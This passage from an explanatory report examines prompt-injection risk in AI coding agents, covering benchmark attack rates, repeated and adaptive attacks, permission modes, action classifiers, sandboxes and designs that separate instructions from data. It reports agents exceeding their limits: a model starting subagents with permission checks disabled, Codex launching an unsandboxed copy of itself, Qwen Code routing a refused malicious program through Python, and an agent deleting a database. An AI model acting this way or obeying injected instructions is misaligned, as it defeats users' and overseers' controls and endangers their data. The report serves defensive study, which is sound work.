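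Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 real attacks against five current models, using imitation tools that recorded the requested actions without carrying them out. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, obeyed eight of the attacks (19%), and the other four models obeyed none. Part of that resistance came from Claude Opus 5.5 returning no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, which also left the user's task undone. Each model gave only one response per attack, so the test covered only the first step of longer attacks.

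| Test | Agent or model | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Cursor and GitHub Copilot, 2025 models | Malicious rule file | 41–84% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Malicious test file | 51.3% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | Malicious test file | 11.8% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious test file | 12.5% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Ordinary injection | 23.3% |
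| *AutoRedClaw* | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Ordinary injection | 16.7% |
| Nakibly and Babo | GPT-5.6 Luna | Real attacks from GitHub | 19% |
| Nakibly and Babo | Four other models | Real attacks from GitHub | 0% |

The companies' own figures are lower. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's August tests, attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna was the most resistant of the three in OpenAI's test but the only model to obey any attacks in the GitHub replay, so a model's rank in one test evidently does little to predict its rank in another.

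Digital Applied (2026) cites an attack success rate of 0.41% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in coding tests with attackers who adapt, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version called it the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

Newer models seem to obey injected instructions less often, but that explains only part of the gap between the companies' figures and the academic ones. Several of the academic tests used complete clients and put the attack in files that agents tend to trust, while the companies' averages cover a different mix of attacks. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) warns that benchmark attacks may be less sophisticated than real ones, and that well-funded attackers may succeed more often.

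#### The US government's comparisons

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking." CAISI reported in 2026 that it had evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models.

That result may not hold for every agent. In *AutoRedClaw*, attacks through AGENTS.md succeeded more often with DeepSeek V4 Pro than with three US models in some agents, including OpenClaw, but in another agent they succeeded least often with DeepSeek. CAISI is also a US agency comparing American products with those of a rival country, so tests by others would be useful. Neither set of results shows what a developer would gain by changing permissions instead of models.

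### Attackers who try again

An attacker who fails once can post another issue. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, because they often use similar text against the same model and some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, an attack might always work on one set-up in 100 and never on the rest. Its average success rate would be 1%, but repeating it 100 times on every set-up would still compromise only that one.

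CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, in which attacks in coding tests succeeded 0.7% of the time with one attempt and 17.5% with 200. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, at least one of 200 would have succeeded about 75% of the time. For Opus 4.6, the attack success rate was 0% with either one or 200 attempts.

That zero applied only to coding. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reports. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with the safeguards on. If the attempts had been independent, success without the safeguards would have been virtually certain long before the 200th. In an older test by the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, repeating the attacks had a similar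 but smaller effect, raising the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases.

Later attempts can also be more likely to succeed than earlier ones, because attackers learn from failure. *IterInject* (2026) describes an automated attacker that rewrote its text after seeing how Claude Code responded. It fully achieved five of nine goals, while attacks without feedback achieved one. It succeeded at all three goals that involved leaking information and two of the three that involved running something once, but it didn't fully achieve any that involved making lasting changes to files. Nine goals are too few for a reliable success rate, but the result shows that testing with fixed attacks can make an agent look safer than it is.

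OpenAI says its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. These percentages count scenarios in which some attack eventually worked, so they are not comparable with success rates per attempt, and GPT-5.1 is now an old model. CAISI likewise concluded from its own experiments that evaluations need to adapt even when a system resists known attacks.

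Human attackers can also find weaknesses in any model if enough of them try. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models without the user noticing. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

Outside a laboratory, an attacker may get less feedback, and each failed attempt may alert the maintainers. But an attacker can test attacks on a private copy, as Khan did with Cline's issue-sorting agent, and post only the version that works, so the target might see just one attempt.

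### Changing the permissions and keeping the model

Trajectory Labs ran the most direct experiment on permissions. Anthropic commissioned it and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The testers built 72 injection scenarios and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts per model and setting. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft or financial fraud.

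| Model and client | Permission setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full Access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | Permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | Auto mode | 0% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the more restrictive setting stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In the four-factor calculation, this is like lowering the chance that the client permits the action from 1 to about 0.31. If the other invented numbers stayed the same, expected compromises would fall from 0.05 a year to about 0.015.

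The Claude results provide almost no evidence about the effect of permissions. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, and the difference between two and zero could easily be chance. The models themselves resisted so many attacks that very few were left for the permission checks to stop. On these attacks, the choice between the two companies' models made more difference than changing the Codex setting.

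Anthropic had an interest in the outcome but did not have access to the scenarios. The attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, which should not have given the newer ones an advantage. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test. Some scenarios were browser tasks, and the testers gave both clients the same browser tools instead of the companies' own, so the figures may not apply to an agent fixing a failing test.

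A more basic problem is that the experiment doesn't measure the effect of broad permissions. Auto-review and auto mode add an automatic check, but they don't remove the agent's access to other projects or keys. Claude Code's auto mode also scans incoming text for injections, which may change how often the model follows them. The experiment shows that checking actions helped one model, but it didn't test what happens when a developer takes away a token or limits the agent to one folder.

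Liu and colleagues also considered a user who blocks the agent from running terminal commands directly. They changed the attack to ask Cursor to put the command in the project's source code instead. In 277 of 314 attempts (88.2%), the resulting file contained the attacker's code, which would run when somebody started the program. Blocking terminal commands would therefore achieve little if the agent could still edit code. The researchers didn't test an agent that could do neither, which would be of little use for programming.

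Agents occasionally loosen permission limits themselves. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes started subagents (helper agents) with permission checks disabled. Together with other ways of getting around safeguards, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task each time. The chance that the client permits an action therefore depends partly on whether the model can change the permission settings.

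Anthropic also compared permission modes in sessions without attackers, by grading sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. It reported finding serious harmful actions that users hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on more sensitive systems. The comparison leaves out full-permission mode, and because it covers only flagged sessions, it doesn't show how often such actions occur across all sessions.

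### How many developers use broad permissions

Users often run Claude Code with permission checks off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started this way before auto mode became the default, and that 62% of users had at some point done this or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. The figures come from Anthropic's own logs, so they are better evidence than a survey, but the company published them to argue for auto mode. They exclude automated jobs, where nobody is present to answer a prompt.

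Many other users grant nearly full permission through individual rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as broad because an interpreter can run whatever code the agent writes. Auto mode ignores such rules, but they apply in other modes.

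UpGuard (2026), a security company, found a similar pattern from outside. In January, it analysed 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public repositories:

| What the file allowed without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| `find`, which searches for files | 29.0% |
| `rm`, which deletes files | 22.2% |
| `curl`, which transfers data over the network | 21.3% |
| `git push`, which uploads code to a repository | 19.7% |
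| Any Python script | 14.5% |
| Any shell command through `bash` | 2.6% |

The `find` command has an option that runs other programs on the files it finds, so a developer who allows it may unknowingly allow much more than searching. Only 1.1% of the permission files contained a rule that forbade anything.

Developers don't normally publish these files, so the ones who did may be less careful than average. UpGuard also counted files, and one developer may have several. The percentages show what people had allowed, but not whether the agent ever used those permissions or whether a sandbox limited them.

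Less is known about what an attacker could reach through these permissions. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which about half of the AI coding tools for VS Code potentially exposed credentials by storing them unsafely. That figure doesn't show how many developers were affected or how many keys were stolen. Estimating the damage factor would require knowing how many laptops have both an unrestricted agent and a key that works on a live system, and no public source gives that number.

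### What nobody has tested

No published study appears to have randomly assigned developers to broad or narrow permissions and then counted compromises or lost data. Any figure for how much full-permission mode increases incidents is therefore untested. Estimates of how much particular restrictions help, such as blocking files outside the project or removing cloud tokens, are also untested. Researchers also haven't shown whether developers with broad permissions become less careful or just use agents for longer and riskier tasks.

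We don't need such a trial to know that an agent with no route to a database can't delete it. But it's uncertain how often that protection would make a difference, and how often an agent with ordinary permissions would find another route.

Incident reports can't be used to measure how much broad permissions raise the risk, because they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Victims may also not notice a stolen key, companies may not disclose the theft, and many reports don't include which permissions the agent had.

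Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all reported incidents happened in full-permission mode, which accounts for a quarter of sessions. The reported rate per session would be three times as high in that mode as in the others. But if people mostly use that mode for long tasks, task length might explain the difference. People might also be more willing to report incidents that fit a familiar warning.

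Even counting attacks correctly takes a lot of work. Nakibly and Babo used a model to help sort hidden text. Of the items that reached manual review, the model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but the researchers confirmed only 32 of those. It had also put 11 real attacks in another category. Counting by the model's labels alone would have overstated the number of attacks more than twentyfold.

The makers of coding agents are best placed to measure this risk better, because their logs record each session's permission mode. They could publish the number of serious harms per 1,000 sessions for each mode, grouped by the type and length of the task. These rates would account for the total number of sessions, which incident reports lack, though they would miss undetected thefts and wouldn't come from a controlled experiment.

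## Which limits reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

The most dependable way to reduce the damage is to keep keys and unrelated files out of an agent's reach. This takes time to set up and prevents the agent from finishing some tasks. Permission prompts stop few dangerous commands because people approve almost everything. Limits on the agent offer little protection against the company that makes it, and none would have revealed the hidden marker in Claude Code.

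### Permission prompts

A permission prompt protects users only if they read it, work out what the command would do and refuse when necessary. Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% in a figure Anthropic published in August 2026. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic's August article also describes a direct test, in which the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a prepared environment. At one point in each session, testers saw a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with people tiring of reading them.

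The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, so a developer working on a live database might refuse dangerous commands more often. Anthropic also used the result to argue for replacing approval prompts with a classifier. But even if real developers refused three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though many of those rejections may be unrelated to safety.

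Approval prompts also usually show the command but not its effects. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compares a confidential project with published work. A downloaded PDF contains an instruction to install a comparison tool. The user sees an ordinary request to install a package and approves it, and the tool sends the confidential design to the attacker.

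Prompts also slow the work down. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default.

### Automatic action classifiers

Claude Code's auto mode allows read-only tools and edits inside the project without a check. A second model, the classifier, checks other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so the agent's justifications can't influence it and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it directly.

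The classifier works in two stages. A quick check, tuned to be cautious, answers only yes or no. If it flags an action, the model considers the same text again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Type of error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
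| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Allowed the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Allowed the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as permission for it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite a branch's history.

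In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so using both checks would have blocked 943.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if nobody is there to answer. The classifier is never supposed to approve sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

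An outside test produced much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on maintenance tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. The automatic checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (13 of 24), 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code (28 of 35) and 93% in Codex (78 of 84). They also blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted actions. Stronger models didn't reliably help.

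Most of these errors came from incomplete requests. A user might ask the agent to delete old files for certain tickets without saying to delete only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules of this kind, which appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output, so the checkers had no access to them. When the researchers added the missing rules, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 2% to 3% of the permitted ones.

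The agents also performed better when they were given the rules. In 384 new runs, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

The researchers took the rules from the benchmark's answer key, so the rules were always complete and correct, but a developer's own rules may not be. The test of these rules also involved no attackers. Still, adding a sentence about scope takes only a minute, and it made these agents safer and more useful.

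### Testing limits one at a time

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) switched individual security settings on and off in six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. They hid attacks in the materials for 23 programming tasks, then counted how many of the attackers' goals the agents achieved and how much of the legitimate work they completed.

| Limit | Attack goals achieved, without → with the limit | Legitimate work completed, without → with the limit |
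|---|---|---|
| Review of actions by a second model | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |
| No network, or approved addresses only | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Filter for injected instructions (one agent) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

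The researchers tested each limit on different tasks and attacks, so the table can't be used to rank them. They also ran all six agents on the same model, GLM-5.2, so the figures don't apply to Claude Code or Codex running their makers' own models.

The list of forbidden commands did well partly because it blocked the commands these attacks used. An attacker who knew the list might find another command with the same effect. Lists of allowed commands can also be bypassed. In one run, Qwen Code refused to run a malicious program directly, but the agent then started it through Python, which was on the allowed list.

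Settings with the same purpose can also differ in effectiveness between products. Limits on file paths cut the attackers' success rate from 100% to zero in Codex but only to 97.5% in Claude Code. Developers therefore need to test a limit in the product they use before relying on it.

### Sandboxes

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits, so they don't depend on the model's judgement. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing also cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

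A sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without file limits, for example, an agent can write a command into a shell startup file. The next time the developer opens a terminal, that command runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

Data can leak even if the agent can reach only approved addresses. For example, approving GitHub so that the agent can push code to the developer's repository could also let it push code to an attacker's. Read-only access doesn't guarantee safety either. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents with read-only web access wrote to a public wiki.

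Blocking the network more completely prevents such leaks but also prevents some useful work. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to install a package, which triggered the attack. Network limits cut Claude Code's attack rate from 100% to zero, but they also reduced the share of legitimate work it completed from 96% to 76%.

A sandbox restricts only the parts of the client that run inside it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands but not file tools, MCP servers or hooks, which run directly on the computer. A container or virtual machine can enclose the whole client.

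Some disclosed failures involved routes that the sandbox didn't cover. In Forever Security's test, Codex started a second copy of itself without a sandbox, and in PromptArmor's demonstration, Antigravity sent data out through its browser. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported that network isolation failed during cybersecurity tests. A developer should test a sandbox before relying on it by trying to open a forbidden file and contact a forbidden address from inside it, using each tool the agent has.

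#### Tracking where data came from

Kim and colleagues built a prototype shell called FLOWSH that makes these limits more precise. It labels files and websites as trusted or untrusted, and as public or confidential. A command inherits the labels of everything it reads. If a command has read both untrusted text and a confidential file, it needs the user's approval to send anything to an address that isn't authorized to receive the confidential data. FLOWSH also holds file changes in a temporary layer until it has checked them, so users can see which protected files a command changed before deciding whether to approve the changes.

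The researchers compared FLOWSH with a loose sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee an action was safe. On 89 command-line tasks, FLOWSH cut approvals per completed task by a factor of 22.5, but agents completed 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks. On 17 office tasks, approvals per completed task fell by a factor of 5.8 and the completion rate fell by 7.9 percentage points. None of the 19 test attacks succeeded when FLOWSH ran without asking for approval, even though the researchers assumed an attacker controlled the model completely once it had read the hostile text. FLOWSH's security guarantees depend on correct labels, and someone has to set the rules for assigning them.

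### Disposable machines and narrow credentials

If every other limit fails, the damage depends on what the agent can still reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this the question of containment.

A disposable machine holds only what the task needs, and the developer deletes it afterwards. Deleting it removes malicious programs that would otherwise keep running, such as the background scripts that the tampered Claude Code extension left behind. It can't retrieve data that has already left the machine or undo a push to a repository.

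OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving agents short-lived credentials that work only for one task and one destination. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a one-hour expiry would not have prevented it, but limiting the token to managing domains would have. Short expiry helps more against theft. Google reported charges of more than $100,000 a day on stolen AI accounts. At that rate, a thief whose key expired after an hour could spend about $4,000.

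OpenAI also points out that stopping an agent may leave its tokens valid, and that cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way. After an incident, a company has to do both and check that the token no longer works. The check matters because a company can delete the wrong token and leave the exposed one active, as Cline did.

Narrow permissions can leave the agent without access it needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that choose permissions for each task. A small specialised model left out at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and Claude Haiku did so in 11%. Haiku granted broader permissions, which let more tasks finish but left more unnecessary access.

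### Separating instructions from data

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under human supervision or another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers changing or deleting data.

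The coding agent in Meta's example can reach and change some production systems, so it reads only material from trusted authors. A developer whose project depends on many outside packages would find that difficult, and could more easily give up the second property by running the agent on a machine without private data. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes. The PocketOS agent deleted a database, apparently without any hostile text prompting it.

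#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds the separation into the agent. It builds on an idea of Willison's, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted text. It writes a short program that sets out the steps.
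2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If a step requires reading untrusted text, a second model without tools reads it and returns a value, such as a summary.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks the labels before passing the value to a tool.

If a user asks an agent to summarize meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague, an instruction hidden in the notes might distort the summary. But it can't add a step that sends the notes to someone else, because the planning model wrote the steps without seeing the notes.

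This protection can make an agent much less useful. In *Twin Agent* (2026), Hu, Jacob and colleagues tested CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. The share of successful attacks fell from 41.5% to zero, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 61.9% to 30.9%. Part of that loss came from allowing fewer retries than the original paper, which reported about 35%. On a different benchmark, Peters-Gill and colleagues found an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and 13.4 for the two strongest. Better models may therefore reduce the loss.

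Neither benchmark tested programming, and CaMeL is poorly suited to it. An agent fixing a failing test usually has to read the error before choosing which file to change, but CaMeL's planning model has to write the program that sets the agent's steps before the agent reads the error.

#### Successors to CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in how several CaMeL agents work together. One agent may include untrusted text in its request to another, which then treats the whole request as trusted. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data separately. It cut the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero, but also lowered the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points. *CaMeLoT*, another successor, adds formal rules for checking plans before they run.

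Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent suits programming better. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted bug report but can't run commands. It sends hints of up to 100 characters to a Safe Agent, which can run commands but never receives the report. With GPT-5.2, the attack success rate fell from 97.0% to zero, and the bug-fix rate stayed about the same, at 62.5% compared with 61.2%. Attacks designed to defeat Twin Agent succeeded 4.7% of the time.

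The design roughly doubled the cost per task and offers no formal guarantee. The Safe Agent also reads the repository directly, so a malicious instruction in a code comment would reach it without passing through a hint.

### Limits on the maker and its suppliers

The limits so far mainly address attackers and mistakes. Checking an agent's maker requires other methods, which catch different problems. The table shows how they apply to the marker that Anthropic hid in Claude Code and to the tampered extension that Cursor's marketplace distributed.

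| Check | Would it have caught the hidden marker? | Would it have caught the tampered extension? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the publisher's name | No, Anthropic was the real publisher | No, the copies carried Anthropic's name |
| Compare the file with the publisher's copy | No, the two would match | Yes, the attacker had changed the file |
| Wait a day before updating | No, the marker lasted almost three months | Yes, the exposure lasted about 11 hours |
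| Monitor which addresses the computer contacts | No, the marker travelled with normal requests | Probably, if someone noticed the attacker's server |
| Record full requests to the model | Possibly, if someone compared the characters | No, the malware contacted the attacker separately |
| Read the program's code | Yes, developers found it this way | Yes, if someone read it before installing |

A sandbox wouldn't have exposed the marker either, since isolation doesn't change what the client sends to the model. Recording requests was more likely to reveal it, because a company with its own gateway received any altered sentence in plain text. But someone would have had to compare the character codes in requests from versions 2.1.90 and 2.1.91.

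The client is easier to inspect if its source code is public. Zhu and colleagues couldn't determine the status of 53% of the security features they looked for in 13 closed-source coding agents, compared with 16% in the products whose source they could examine. They studied Claude Code using an unofficial copy of source code recovered from one of its packages. Public code helps only if someone reads it and it matches the program that users install.

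Extensions and MCP servers need checking again after updates. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may gain the ability to change data, and advises companies to block new abilities until someone reviews them.

#### Pinning and security updates

*Pinning* means staying on a chosen version until someone approves a newer one. It gives a company time to examine an update but keeps old flaws in place. A company that had pinned a version of Claude Code with the flaws Check Point found would have stayed exposed after Anthropic fixed them.

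A short delay is a reasonable compromise for ordinary updates. Waiting a day would have avoided both the malicious Cline release and the tampered extension. For an urgent security fix, waiting may be riskier than updating. In that case, a company can confirm the version in the maker's security notice, compare the file with the maker's copy and install the update at once. Smaller teams may not have anyone to do this regularly.

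### The laptop, set up for one task

The developer with the failing test can combine several of these limits:

1. **Start a fresh container or virtual machine** with a copy of this project, and run the whole client inside it.
2. **Read the project's settings and instruction files.** Remove any hooks and MCP servers that the task doesn't need.
3. **Replace the real `.env` file** with one that contains only test values.
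4. **Create a separate login for the model**, with a short life and a spending limit if the provider offers them.
5. **Allow connections only to the model and a package registry**, and record them.
6. **State the scope in the request.** The agent may change this project's code and tests and install packages already on the project's list. It should stop and ask if it needs anything else.
7. **Keep automatic checks on.** According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings can't switch Claude Code to full-permission mode.
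8. **Copy out only the proposed changes.** Review them before running them on the laptop, then delete the container and cancel the login.

Sharing the laptop's own project folder with the container would be easier than copying it, but the agent could then add a command to the folder's Git hooks, and Git might later run that command outside the container.

| On the laptop | Can the agent reach it now? | What remains exposed |
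|---|---|---|
| Source code and tests of this project | Yes, a copy | The agent could leak the code or make a harmful change that the developer misses |
| Other projects and personal documents | No | – |
| SSH keys | No | – |
| Cloud tokens | No | – |
| `.env` file | Only the test version | Test values |
| Browser data | No | – |
| Shell startup files | Only the container's own | Nothing after deletion |
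| Network | The model and the registry | Data can still leave through either connection |
| Login for the model (added for this task) | Yes | A thief could use it until it expires or the developer cancels it |

The entries marked "No" assume the container has no flaw that lets a program escape. The model provider still receives whatever the agent reads, and the client could still contain something like the hidden marker. If a malicious package runs during installation, it can read the project and the model login, but it won't find the developer's other keys.

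The setup also restricts the developer. If the test fails because a cloud token has expired, the agent can't renew it or check whether a new one works. The developer would have to do that by hand, or create a token that works only on the test system and expires the same day.
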